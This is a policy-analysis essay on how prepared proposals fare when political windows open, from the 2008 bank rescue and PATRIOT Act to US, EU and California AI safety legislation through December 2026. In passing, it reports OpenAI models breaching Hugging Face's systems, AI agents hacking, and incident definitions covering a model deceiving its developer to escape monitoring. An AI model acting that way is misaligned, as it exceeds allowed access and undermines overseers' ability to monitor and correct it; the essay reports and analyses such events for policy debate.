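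The three-page bill followed on 20 September. The U.S. Treasury's *Legislative Proposal for Treasury Authority to Purchase Mortgage-Related Assets* (2008) would have let the secretary buy up to $700 billion of mortgage-related assets over two years, on whatever terms he chose. No court or agency could have reviewed his decisions. The bill did not specify how he would select or price the assets.

Hardly anyone in Congress had expected Treasury's proposal to buy mortgage-related assets. The Congressional Research Service's *Proposal to Allow Treasury to Buy Mortgage-Related Assets to Address Financial Instability* (2008) relied on a copy that a news service had emailed out that morning. The bill had grown to 110 pages by 28 September, according to the legal publisher CCH. Congress had added several layers of oversight and some limits on executive pay.

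The memo probably saved the Treasury some time, since Swagel says the options were already familiar in September. But bankers and investors had been recommending asset purchases for months, so officials would have known of the idea without it.

Paulson intended to buy assets. He disliked the idea of the government owning banks, and Swagel believes not one House Republican would have voted for a bill to buy bank shares. But asset purchases proved too slow. Jester and colleagues describe more than 20,000 mortgage securities, each backed by a different pool of loans, and advisers told the Treasury it probably couldn't run even test auctions before December. Swagel expected later auctions to reach $5 billion or $10 billion a month. At that rate, it would have taken 20 to 40 months to spend $200 billion, the least officials thought would make a difference.

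Buying shares would strengthen a bank immediately, and the Treasury could offer every bank the same terms. The act Congress passed on 3 October allowed share purchases because it let the Treasury buy any financial instrument it considered necessary for stability, after consulting the Federal Reserve chairman. Swagel argues that even the three-page draft covered shares in mortgage lenders, since it included instruments "related to" mortgages, but that is a generous reading.

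Officials had been working on a plan to match private investment in banks, but by October there was almost no private investment to match. The plan they used instead went, in Swagel's words, from "not far past the starting line to completion in just four days". On 13 October the nine largest banks agreed to sell shares to the Treasury under a $250 billion programme. Banks soon became more willing to lend to one another, but the government had also begun guaranteeing bank debt, so it is hard to say how much the share purchases contributed. In November, Paulson cancelled the asset purchases.

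Asset purchases were not ready in September 2008 by Herweg and colleagues' rule, because nobody had found a way to carry them out in time. Legislators still found them acceptable enough to give the Treasury its money. Øvald, whose research Brookings describes, argues that reaching the agenda produces a commitment to act rather than a finished proposal. The 2008 case fits that argument, since officials settled much of the content after the vote.

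The same crisis offers a better example of a ready proposal, because the two parties had done much of the drafting and bargaining before the emergency. The Bush administration had tried for years to strengthen regulation of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the government-backed companies behind much of the American mortgage market, and the House had passed a bill in 2007. Paulson told the Miller Center that he got the powers he needed only when both companies were "getting ready to implode". On 13 July 2008 he asked Congress for those powers along with new money, and Congress enacted them 17 days later. The government took control of both companies on 7 September.

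### The Cyberspace Solarium Commission

Congress created the Cyberspace Solarium Commission in the 2019 defence authorisation act to work out a strategy against cyberattacks. Senator Angus King and Representative Mike Gallagher co-chaired it. The commission published 82 recommendations on 11 March 2020. In testimony to the Senate, King, Gallagher and Inglis said the commission had then turned these into 54 legislative proposals and given them to the relevant committees. The think tank FDD (2020) counted 52 proposals.

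On 3 December 2020, Senator Angus King's *Solarium Co-Chairs Welcome 26 Recommendations in 2021 National Defense Authorization Act* (2020) announced that the final defence bill contained 26 of the co-chairs' recommendations. Ten days later the public learned that hackers had hidden malicious code in updates to SolarWinds software, which many federal agencies used. The United States later blamed Russian intelligence.

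Congress had therefore settled the text before it knew about the hack. President Trump vetoed the bill for unrelated reasons, and Congress overrode him on 1 January 2021. The hack doesn't seem to have won the bill extra votes, since the House majority for the override was slightly smaller than the one that first passed it. The recommendations became law through an expected annual bill, and legislators from the commission sat on the committees that wrote it.

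The Cyberspace Solarium Commission's final count was 25 enacted recommendations. The National Security Archive's *Cyberspace Solarium Recommendations in FY21 National Defense Authorization Act* (2020) matches them to sections of the law. The proposal for a National Cyber Director, who would coordinate policy from the White House, became a single section, while one recommendation on the federal cyber workforce became seven. The act also contained about 50 cyber provisions that came from congressional committees, members and staff. Congress was evidently ready to legislate on cybersecurity without the commission, although it might not have created a National Cyber Director.

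Other recommendations did pass after SolarWinds. The commission had proposed a law requiring companies to report serious cyber incidents. Supporters failed to get such a requirement into the defence act of December 2021, but Congress passed one in March 2022, 15 months after the hack became public. By then a ransomware attack had shut down the Colonial fuel pipeline, and Russia had invaded Ukraine, which raised fears of further attacks. A draft was ready throughout, but supporters still had to bargain over who must report, how quickly and to which agency. Another of the commission's ideas, a fund for responding to major attacks, passed in November 2021 as part of President Biden's infrastructure bill, which also would have passed without SolarWinds. MSSP Alert's *U.S. Cybersecurity Stance Shows Some Improvement* had noted the fund's inclusion in Biden's infrastructure plan.

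Gabsherm writes that roughly 80 per cent of the recommendations were implemented over five years, but such figures depend heavily on what counts as implemented. In August 2021, Industrial Cyber's *U.S. Cyberspace Solarium Commission identifies progress in cybersecurity implementation measures* (2021) reported that about 35 per cent were complete or nearly complete and another 44 per cent were "on track". A year later, CSC 2.0's *2022 Annual Report on Implementation* (2022), from the commission's successor, listed 25 as implemented, 23 as nearing implementation, 22 as on track and 12 as making limited progress or facing serious barriers. The success rate was 30 per cent counting only implemented recommendations, 59 per cent including those nearing implementation, and 85 per cent also including those on track.

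In each case, former members and staff of the commission were judging their own work, though they were fairly careful about it. The Cyberspace Solarium Commission's *2021 Annual Report on Implementation* (2021) uses "success" only for protecting infrastructure, and treats passing a law as a step towards it.

### Surveillance proposals before the PATRIOT Act

President George W. Bush signed the USA PATRIOT Act on 26 October 2001, 45 days after the attacks of 11 September. It widened the government's powers of surveillance, detention and financial investigation. Congress had already seen several important parts of the act in earlier bills, but officials and legislators put the whole together that autumn. *The USA PATRIOT Act Was Planned Before 9/11* (Van Bergen, 2002) goes further than this evidence supports in claiming that the act was "already written and ready to go" long before the attacks.

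| Power in the 2001 act | Earlier history |
|---|---|
| Wiretaps that follow a suspect from phone to phone in intelligence cases | Police could already use them in criminal cases, under a 1986 law |
| Wiretaps for a longer list of terrorism offences | The Clinton administration proposed a longer list in 1995 |
| Nationwide orders to record whom a suspect contacts online | Clinton officials and several senators proposed versions in 2000 |
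| Secret searches, with notice given later | The Senate passed a version in a 1999 drugs bill, but it did not become law |
| Special measures against foreign banks suspected of money laundering | A House committee approved a bill in 2000, but it went no further |
| Detention of non-citizens whom the attorney general certifies as terrorism suspects | Mostly new |

In some cases the drafters needed only to extend an existing power. *The USA PATRIOT Act*, the Justice Department's defence of the law, argues that investigators had used roving wiretaps against ordinary criminals for years, and quotes a legislator saying that what was good for the mob should be good for terrorists. That argument was also available before 2001, but it hadn't been enough to get the power extended.

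Wiretapping proposals had failed in an earlier window. In July 1996 a passenger jet exploded off Long Island, which many people at first took for terrorism, and a bomb went off at the Atlanta Olympics. The House passed an anti-terrorism bill on 2 August. According to the privacy group EPIC, the House removed the bill's wiretapping provisions after civil liberties groups protested. Some of the same ideas passed easily in 2001, though the arguments for them were not much better. The September 11 attacks had killed nearly 3,000 people, and few members of Congress were willing to be seen blocking the response.

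The prospects for the money-laundering measures had also improved before the attacks. Phil Gramm, who strongly opposed them, lost the chair of the Senate Banking Committee in June 2001, when one senator left the Republican Party and gave the Democrats control of the Senate. The measures might have made progress that year without the attacks, though probably not so quickly.

The administration published its draft on 19 September, according to the ACLU's *Wiretapping Provisions of Anti-Terrorism Legislation* (2001). Congress then changed it considerably. Leahy (2001), in *The Uniting and Strengthening America Act of 2001*, told the Senate that the revised bill was neither the administration's original nor what its sponsors would have written on their own. For example, the administration wanted to hold certified suspects indefinitely, but Congress required the government to charge them or begin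 deportation within seven days. Congress also set many of the surveillance powers to expire at the end of 2005.

### Handbooks for a new president

The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, prepared for a policy window in 1980 by drafting *Mandate for Leadership*, a book of roughly 2,000 recommendations for federal departments. Heritage gave a draft to Ronald Reagan's advisers shortly after he won the election and published the book, about 1,100 pages long, in January 1981. Heritage later reported that the administration had carried out or begun about 60 per cent of the recommendations within a year.

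Heritage calculated that figure itself, and it counted starting on a proposal the same as finishing it. It was similarly generous in 2018, when it announced that Donald Trump had embraced 64 per cent of the 334 recommendations in a later edition. That total included ideas the administration was only considering.

In April 2023 Heritage published a new edition of about 900 pages as part of Project 2025, which also recruited and trained possible appointees. During the 2024 campaign Trump said he knew nothing about the project. After he took office, journalists and opponents did much of the counting of how many of his actions matched the book. CNN examined 53 executive actions from his first week and found that 36 resembled the book's proposals.

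CNN's 68 per cent is the share of Trump's actions that resembled something in the book, while Heritage's 60 per cent is the share of its own recommendations that Reagan took up. A figure like CNN's can be high even if the president ignores most of the book, because a long enough book will contain most of what a like-minded president does.

Both presidents would have adopted some of the recommendations anyway. *Mandate for Leadership* called for large cuts in income tax rates, but two members of Congress, Jack Kemp and William Roth, had introduced such a plan in 1977, and Reagan had campaigned on it. Project 2025 recommended removing job protections from many civil servants who work on policy. Trump had ordered this in October 2020, and a month before Project 2025 published its book, he promised to do it again. He signed a new order on his first day back in office.

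It can also be hard to say whether a president followed a recommendation. Project 2025 proposed shrinking and reorganising the US Agency for International Development, but the administration closed it in 2025. A reader could count this as an adopted recommendation or as a different policy with some of the same supporters.

Many of the people who wrote the book had close ties to the administration. CNN found that at least 140 people from Trump's first administration had contributed to Project 2025. One of them, Russell Vought, wrote the chapter on the president's executive office and then returned to his old job as budget director. If Vought did in office what he had recommended in the book, it may have recorded his intentions without affecting them. But the book could still have helped by giving other appointees the same instructions before they took office.

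A fairer test would use only recommendations specific to the handbook, leaving out those already in the candidate's speeches, earlier executive orders or long-standing party policy. A researcher could then compare the adoption rate of the remaining recommendations with that of similar ideas conservatives had proposed elsewhere. The published scorecards don't include this comparison.

### Model bills in the states

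State legislatures offer far more cases. The American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC) brings conservative state legislators together with companies and advocacy groups to write model bills, which legislators can introduce in their own states with few changes. In 2011, for example, a Florida legislator introduced a resolution on corporate taxes that still included ALEC's description of its mission.

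In *Who Passes Business's "Model Bills"?*, Alexander Hertel-Fernandez (2014) used two datasets on ALEC bills to find out who copied them. The data supported his argument that legislators turn to outside drafts when they lack the time and staff to write their own, and especially when they already sympathise with business. Many state legislators work part-time, with little or no personal staff, so a finished bill saves them work they might otherwise not do at all.

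This can be reconciled with the experiment by Schiff and Schiff, in which legislatures with more staff were more likely to respond to an email about AI. Busy legislators don't have time to read about a new subject, but introducing somebody else's bill saves them time.

A 2019 investigation by *USA Today*, the *Arizona Republic* and the Center for Public Integrity used software to compare state bills with model legislation from ALEC and many other groups. It found more than 10,000 bills over eight years that legislators had copied almost entirely from these models. More than 2,100 of them became law.

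That is a success rate of about 21 per cent. State legislatures enact about a fifth of all bills introduced, so the copied bills did not do noticeably better than the rest. This doesn't prove that the drafts were useless. Copying makes a bill so easy to introduce that legislators probably put forward many with little chance of passing. And without a model to copy, some of those 2,100 laws might not have existed, or might have taken another form, which the success rate doesn't measure.

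### Prepared proposals that failed

In December 2012 a gunman killed 20 children and six adults at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut. Gun-control groups already had a familiar proposal to extend background checks to private sales. Federal law had required licensed dealers to run these checks on buyers since the 1990s. The Senate had passed a bill on gun-show sales in 1999, after the Columbine school shooting, but the House had not agreed to it.

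In 2013, two senators with high ratings from the National Rifle Association, the Democrat Joe Manchin and the Republican Pat Toomey, wrote a compromise amendment on background checks for gun buyers. It would have required checks for sales at gun shows and online, exempted most sales between friends and relatives, and banned a national gun registry. In polls, around 90 per cent of Americans supported wider checks. On 17 April, 54 senators voted for the amendment, six short of the 60 it needed.

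The proposal was workable and fairly cheap, and most of the public supported it, but too few legislators were receptive. It seems more useful to say that supporters got a well-prepared proposal onto the agenda and then failed at the second coupling, the search for a majority, than to say that the proposal wasn't ready. If the definition of a ready proposal included receptive legislators, a ready proposal could hardly ever fail for political reasons.

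State legislatures reacted differently to the same shooting. Colorado, for example, required background checks for most private gun sales in March 2013. The state's Democrats controlled both chambers and the governor's office, and needed only a simple majority. That September, voters recalled two state senators who had supported the new gun laws, which suggests why some U.S. senators had been nervous.

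Supporters of cap-and-trade had prepared for even longer, and their political window looked unusually promising. Congress had adopted emissions trading to reduce acid rain in 1990, and senators had voted on plans for greenhouse gases in 2003, 2005 and 2008. In January 2009 a coalition of large companies and environmental groups published a detailed blueprint. Barack Obama, who had campaigned on cap-and-trade, took office the same month with large majorities in both houses. His Republican opponent, John McCain, had also supported it.

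The House passed a climate bill of about 1,400 pages in June 2009, by 219 votes to 212. Senators from coal and manufacturing states worried about energy prices during a severe recession, and health reform took up much of the year. The Democrats lost their sixtieth Senate seat in January 2010. To attract votes, the senators negotiating a Senate bill offered to allow more offshore oil drilling. In April, the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded, and oil began spilling into the Gulf of Mexico. The spill made the drilling offer, one of the bill's main concessions, much harder to defend, although such a disaster might otherwise have helped an environmental bill. Lindsey Graham, the Republican among the negotiators, withdrew that month, and the Democratic leadership gave up in July without a Senate vote.

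The political scientist Theda Skocpol later argued that the bill's supporters had relied too much on bargaining with companies and had built no popular movement to pressure Congress. If she was right, they had spent years preparing the policy but too little time building political support for it. Even so, such a movement might not have persuaded senators from states that depended on coal.

### Was preparation the cause?

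People remember these proposals because of how they ended, so a success rate calculated from them would be meaningless, but some comparisons between them are informative. Wiretapping proposals failed in 1996 and passed in 2001, and background checks failed in the Senate and passed in Colorado. Each time, the proposals were broadly similar and already well known, and the result depended on the scale of the event or the number of votes available. This is good evidence that preparation isn't enough, but it doesn't show what would have happened without preparation.

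Measuring the effect of drafting in advance would require comparing prepared and unprepared proposals in the same window. The bank rescue comes closest to such a comparison. Officials designed a programme in four days, and it replaced the one they had favoured since the spring. But those officials had advantages that few advocates have, including expert staff, outside lawyers and hundreds of billions of dollars that Congress had already approved. Hertel-Fernandez's findings also suggest that a finished draft matters most to people who can't easily write their own.

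Preparation probably influenced what these laws contained more than whether Congress acted. After 11 September, Congress would almost certainly have passed some anti-terrorism law. It is much less likely that it would have produced a long section on money laundering within six weeks if committees had not already spent years arguing about one.

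## AI policy windows from ChatGPT to December 2026

AI was on the US federal agenda well before ChatGPT, but mostly as a source of economic growth and national power. Daniel Schiff (2023), in *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses*, used Kingdon's framework to analyse 63 federal strategy documents from 2016 to 2020. The documents mentioned ethics more often than he expected of technology policy, but the events and statistics in them were overwhelmingly about the economy and competition with other countries. Most of the proposed solutions, such as paying for research, widening access to data and training more engineers, had the same focus.

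Schiff suggests that the criteria for survival explain part of this. Agencies could support privacy because engineers seemed to have technical fixes for it, while proposals to reduce inequality were harder to fit with prevailing American values. When agencies did take up an ethical concern, they often gave an economic reason, as when they promoted trustworthy AI so that more consumers would adopt it. Schiff calls these explanations preliminary, and strategy documents can't show what agencies did. But the documents suggest that officials had few worked-out proposals for restraining a dangerous model when they suddenly had reason to want them.

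### The first window, 2022 to 2025

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and within months politicians in several countries were asking how to regulate systems like it. People had seen what the technology could do, but no disaster had happened, so anyone proposing safety rules had to argue from harms that might come later.

The European Union already had a bill under way, the AI Act, which the European Commission had proposed in April 2021. It would ban a few uses of AI and set strict rules for risky ones, such as hiring. General-purpose models fitted this scheme badly because they have no single use. Some advocates had pointed this out early on, and the member governments had added general-purpose AI to their version of the bill, which they adopted a week after ChatGPT appeared. In June 2023 the European Parliament proposed specific duties for developers of these models. That November,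 France, Germany and Italy tried to replace those duties with voluntary codes, but binding rules survived the final negotiations in December.

Under the final act, developers must evaluate the most capable models for serious risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. A model belongs in this group by default if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. ChatGPT changed the contents of a bill that would have passed in some form anyway.

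Congress had no such bill. In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told senators that the government should license powerful models. That September, senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, published a short framework that included a licensing body, but Congress did not act on it. In October 2023 President Biden instead issued an executive order, which needed no vote in Congress. It required companies to report very large training runs, above 10²⁶ calculations, and to share the results of safety tests, which leading companies had voluntarily promised in July to run. The Commerce Department also set up an AI Safety Institute. Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

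In California, state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It would have required developers of the most expensive models to write safety protocols, hire outside auditors every year and be able to shut a model down completely. It would also have created a Board of Frontier Models to oversee these models, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe, but he wanted rules based on evidence about what AI systems could do. He also objected that the bill selected models by their size and cost without considering how people used them.

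Newsom then asked a group of experts for advice, and they recommended more transparency. Wiener had meanwhile returned with a smaller bill, SB 53. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* recounts how he expanded it the following summer into a broader transparency measure. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto. Large developers must now publish their safety frameworks, report critical incidents to the state and refrain from retaliating against whistleblowers. Wiener kept the written protocols but gave up the audits, the shutdown requirement and the new board. SB 1047 had in effect served as a trial bill for SB 53, and the whole process took about 20 months. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) stresses that the law's effect also depends on choices California is still making about how to implement it.

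### Leicht's verdict on the first window

Some people who wanted stronger rules thought advocates had tried to do too much. Leicht wrote in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy* (December 2024) that the window had been "too small for the ambitions thrown at it". SB 1047 had failed, Biden's order was in danger, and the EU AI Act was unpopular in the member states that mattered most to AI. He doubted that two years of advocacy had much improved the chances of passing comprehensive safety legislation by 2028.

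One of his reasons was that advocates were trying to regulate systems that did not exist yet. Such rules would have imposed immediate costs on companies without noticeably improving anyone's life. Warnings could also backfire. Briefings on AI and engineered pathogens left some policymakers with more urgency than the evidence then justified, and advocates lost credibility when studies found little immediate danger.

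Leicht also thought advocates had made lasting enemies. In Europe they had joined a broad coalition to save the whole AI Act, so they shared the blame for unpopular parts they had not asked for. In California, concessions by SB 1047's sponsor did not win over its opponents, and Leicht expected them to organise faster next time. He would have used the window mainly to build and protect institutions such as the AI safety institutes, which could gain expertise and be trusted when the dangers became more concrete. He accepted that this argument is weaker if AI could become very dangerous without smaller accidents first.

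Later events support part of this. Biden's order did not survive the change of president, although the AI Safety Institute did, renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Sponsors of a leading bill in late 2026 want to give CAISI large new powers. But California passed SB 53 within ten months of Leicht's article, despite the opposition he had expected to grow stronger. SB 53 was much weaker than SB 1047, so its success fits his advice to ask for less. Still, Wiener might not have got the weaker bill passed without first proposing the stronger one.

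### January to August 2026

The Trump administration's main aim at first was to remove obstacles to AI companies. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* traces this aim through an action plan in July 2025, an executive order that December and recommendations to Congress in March 2026. The administration wanted preemption, in which a federal law displaces state laws on the same subject. Congress had already refused to displace state AI laws without federal rules to replace them. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year block on state AI regulation from a budget bill. Supporters of preemption therefore had a reason to offer federal safety rules in exchange.

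Some members of Congress were still proposing fairly modest measures that spring. On 26 March, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Don Beyer and Mike Lawler introduced a bill that would set transparency requirements for how companies build and train large models, according to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Beyer, Lawler Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Promote AI Foundation Model Transparency* (2026).

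In April, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking abilities. Bullock (2026) writes in *Congress Should Do Something* that the policy debate changed remarkably after this announcement, most visibly among administration officials, who had spent months dismissing AI's risks to national security. By late May, Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring* had reported that a bill, SB 315, had passed in Illinois and that Trump's officials were renegotiating a planned executive order. In June, Trump signed an order on assessing models before their release.

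Also in June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a 269-page draft of the Great American AI Act. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group thought it did too little about advanced AI. Several members of both parties supported the draft. But the House Democratic Commission on AI opposed it within hours, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Bullock thought it was the best federal framework proposed so far, but that its preemption of state laws was so broad that it would do more harm than good as written.

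Parts of the draft closely resembled state law. FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares it with SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, a similar law of December 2025, and finds only a few notable differences in the definitions. The state laws define a catastrophic risk as one that could cause great harm in a single incident, while the federal draft doesn't require the harm to come from a single incident. The draft also counts some events in which nobody was hurt as safety incidents, but it leaves out cases in which a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring, which the state laws include. Starting from California's text probably made the federal draft quicker to write and let its drafters concentrate on what they wanted to change.

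In July, OpenAI models breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. On 23 July, Obernolte, Trahan and four other members introduced the part of their draft on the most advanced models as the FRONTIER Act. *Congress moves at tech pace* points out that this was seven weeks after the draft appeared, which is fast for Congress. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), the bill would have set national standards for transparency, independent audits and incident reports. Its sponsors had published the substance before the breach, so the breach can't have given them the idea, but it may have led them to introduce the bill sooner.

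The same day, Baeza Garcia (2026), in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*, reported on a more direct response, a bill to let the government shut down or restrict risky models. Its sponsors, Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran, also wanted developers to build in a way to shut models down. SB 1047 had contained much the same requirement two years earlier.

Congress did little with these bills over the summer. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found in mid-September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. In the Senate, Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz cancelled a session to amend and vote on AI legislation before the August recess, saying he wanted to concentrate on child safety.

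### The September talks

Early in September, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could cause human extinction. Other current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI also spoke publicly about their fears. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) describes members of Congress promoting their existing bills with new energy. Hawley and Blumenthal, for example, demanded a vote on their 2025 proposal for a federal programme to evaluate advanced AI. They now cited that summer's hacking by AI agents as the reason to pass it. Kingdon would have called this coupling, because the senators had proposed their solution before the incidents happened.

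The most likely route to a law was a different bill, which Cruz was negotiating with John Thune, the Republican majority leader, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. It built on a bill that Thune and Klobuchar had got through committee in the previous Congress. On 10 September, Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that senators might introduce it the following week. The next day, Gold (2026) reported in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* that the senators were divided over how far it should go.

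*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarises the terms Reuters had learned from people close to the talks. The draft would have required developers to design their most advanced models with the aim of preventing catastrophes. The government could have blocked the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could have challenged that decision in court. The draft would also have overridden state AI laws. The senators had not settled how much power the government should have or who would test the models, and they had not published a text.

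House Speaker Mike Johnson said that companies could regulate themselves. On 14 September, Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax and wrote that AI needed no guardrail except a strong and smart president. On 16 September, Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, judged the chance of action before the November elections "essentially shut". The same day, a large group of organisations sent Senate leaders a letter, published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). Their minimum demands were safety standards set by the government, compulsory independent audits and no trade of strong state laws for weaker federal ones.

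*Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported on 29 September that the talks were at a standstill. Cruz and Klobuchar both said that the committee would not act before the election. Virginia's Mark Warner then tried to get a separate AI safety bill through the Senate, but a Republican blocked it by objecting (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*).

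### The White House acts alone

On the day of that report, the White House announced an accord on frontier AI, and Trump issued an order with it, which he could do without Congress. A White House body called the Super Intelligence Force has since told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) in *The strongest AI bills yet*. They also say the administration now in effect requires approval before a company releases an advanced model.

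These measures go a long way towards what the advocates had demanded two weeks before the order, although auditors may be less independent when the companies choose and pay them. The measures are also easy to undo. Trump revoked Biden's order with a signature, and he or a later president could revoke this one the same way. A law would be harder to repeal, and Congress could attach penalties to it.

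Companies were also drafting legislation. In October, *Politico* published a leaked bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the bill was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release. He worried that passing it would close the window to anything stronger, which is one of the ways Kingdon thought windows close.

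In the November midterm elections, Democrats won control of the Congress that meets in January. On 19 November, Jacobs and Beyer, now joined by the Republican Celeste Maloy, published the outline of a SAFE AI Act. Beyer said in their statement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), that they were still seeking comments from experts and working with the relevant committees. They published a full draft about two weeks later. Senator Adam Schiff of California announced his MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to the Targeted News Service. Trahan also produced a revised FRONTIER Act.

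Hashim and colleagues find that the three bills have a similar structure, in which a new regulator in the Commerce Department would organise the evaluation of advanced models and the government could block dangerous ones.

| | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act | Revised FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Jacobs, Beyer and Maloy, from both parties | Adam Schiff, Democrat | Trahan, Democrat |
| Who evaluates models | Government staff inside the companies | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations |
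| Main condition on developers | Meet safety standards set by the government | Get a licence before release | No binding federal safety standards |
| Stronger state laws | Stay in force | Stay in force | Stay in force |

Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest. It would make developers liable for some harm to others that their models cause without being instructed to. It would also let CAISI limit how quickly companies increase their models' abilities and require human oversight of AI research. Most of the act would take effect only after 18 months, which Hashim and colleagues think is far too long. The commerce secretary's power to halt a model in an emergency would take effect almost immediately.

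Jacobs and Beyer asked for transparency in March, and by December they wanted government evaluators inside companies. A colleague who had found the March bill ambitious might now see it as the cautious option.

### Where the provisions came from

The idea of independent verification organisations goes back at least to 2019, when Jack Clark, then at OpenAI, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield proposed that governments license private regulators and require AI companies to hire one. The government would set the outcomes, and the regulators would compete to find good ways of achieving them. A 2025 California bill, SB 813, took up a version in which private bodies would certify AI developers, giving them some protection in lawsuits. It did not pass. The FRONTIER Act of July 2026 included independent audits, and in December both its revised version and the MONITOR Act relied on verification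 organisations.

The resemblance doesn't prove that each drafter copied the last. American companies have for generations hired outside accountants to check their books, and anyone familiar with that system might suggest something similar for AI. SB 1047 had also included yearly audits. A congressional aide drafting a bill in 2026 could have learned of the idea from any of these sources.

Licensing has a shorter and more public history. Altman recommended it in 2023, and Hawley and Blumenthal put it in their framework. Critics objected that it would hurt smaller rivals, and Congress did not adopt it. The idea returned in the MONITOR Act, after the administration had begun approving releases in practice. The act's supporters can now say they are writing existing practice into law, which sounds less radical than creating a new licensing system.

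The idea of placing evaluators inside AI companies became prominent later still. On 13 September 2026, Senator Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, called independent monitors within the companies one of the most promising suggestions he had heard. Less than three months later, the draft SAFE AI Act assigned this monitoring to government staff. The idea had precedents. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept resident inspectors at power plants since the late 1970s, and OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in August 2024 to let the AI Safety Institute test their models before release.

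An idea can therefore get into a serious bill quickly if officials have seen something like it work elsewhere. None of the three bills has passed, so their history can't show whether ideas that specialists have discussed longer are more likely to become law.

### Why Congress did not act in September

Observers have offered four explanations for the failure of the September talks: Congress had no agreed text, there were too few working days before the election, Trump opposed legislation, and the parties disagreed about preemption. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) contains some evidence for each. Most of that evidence is politicians' statements from the time, and they had reasons to blame one another.

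Shortage of time is the weakest of the four. John Barrasso, the second-ranking Senate Republican, mentioned the tight schedule, and the House was about to leave for six weeks. But congressional leaders can change the calendar when they badly want something. Congress passed the 2008 bank rescue in 13 days, also just before an election. Cruz had also cancelled his committee's session before August, when there was more time. On 29 September, he said the committee would have to wait until after the election because the two parties had not agreed on the bill. By 4 December, a month after the election, Hashim and colleagues counted three serious frontier AI bills, and Cruz's was not among them.

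Congress had the FRONTIER Act, the kill-switch bill and the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, several of which had sponsors from both parties, but it had no draft that enough members would vote for. The Senate negotiators seem to have got stuck on quite specific questions. Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts to test their models, while other senators, such as the Republican Thom Tillis, wanted industry to take the lead. More drafts would not have settled this disagreement about what the law should do.

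Preemption made agreement harder. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee, opposed overriding state laws if the federal standard was weak, and so did the groups that signed the ARI letter. But preemption can't be the whole explanation, because Hawley and Blumenthal's bill on federal testing didn't depend on a bargain over state laws and didn't get a vote either. Stan says the main fight in the Senate talks was over who would run the tests.

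All three December bills leave stronger state laws in place, and only one has a Republican sponsor. Obernolte co-led the FRONTIER Act when it included preemption, but he has not formally joined the revised version, though Trahan says they are still talking. If preemption drew Republican support, removing it may have made the bills more attractive to Democrats but harder to pass. Trahan may have made other changes that Obernolte dislikes, so his absence is weak evidence.

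The timing suggests that Trump's September posts did not cause the Senate's difficulties. Gold reported disagreements among the senators by 11 September, three days before Trump called the danger a hoax. But his general opposition to new restrictions was already well known and may have made Republican senators more cautious from the start. Some were willing to contradict him, including Tillis, who rejected the word "hoax".

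In the House, opposition from the leadership is the better explanation. The FRONTIER Act was already drafted, had sponsors from both parties and included the preemption that many Republicans wanted. A bill needs only a simple majority in the House, but the Speaker largely controls which bills reach the floor, and Johnson did not want an AI bill. He and Trump held similar views and were planning a joint meeting with AI executives, so it is hard to say whether Johnson was following the president or his own judgement.

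The two chambers therefore seem to have failed for different reasons. House leaders did not want a law, and Senate negotiators who did want one could not agree on its strength. The new Congress will make it easier to tell how much each obstacle mattered. From January, Democrats will control the schedule for two years, but they will still need Republican votes to reach 60 in the Senate, and Trump can veto what they pass. If a bill without preemption gets 60 votes and he vetoes it, he was the larger obstacle. If it never gets 60, disagreement among senators would have stopped it whatever he thought.

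## Preparing AI safety proposals before a window opens

Two years before Kingdon's book appeared, the economist Milton Friedman made a similar argument in a new preface to *Capitalism and Freedom*. He wrote that only a crisis, actual or perceived, produces real change, and that when one comes, "the actions that are taken depend on the ideas that are lying around". He saw his job as developing alternatives to existing policies and keeping them available until politicians needed them.

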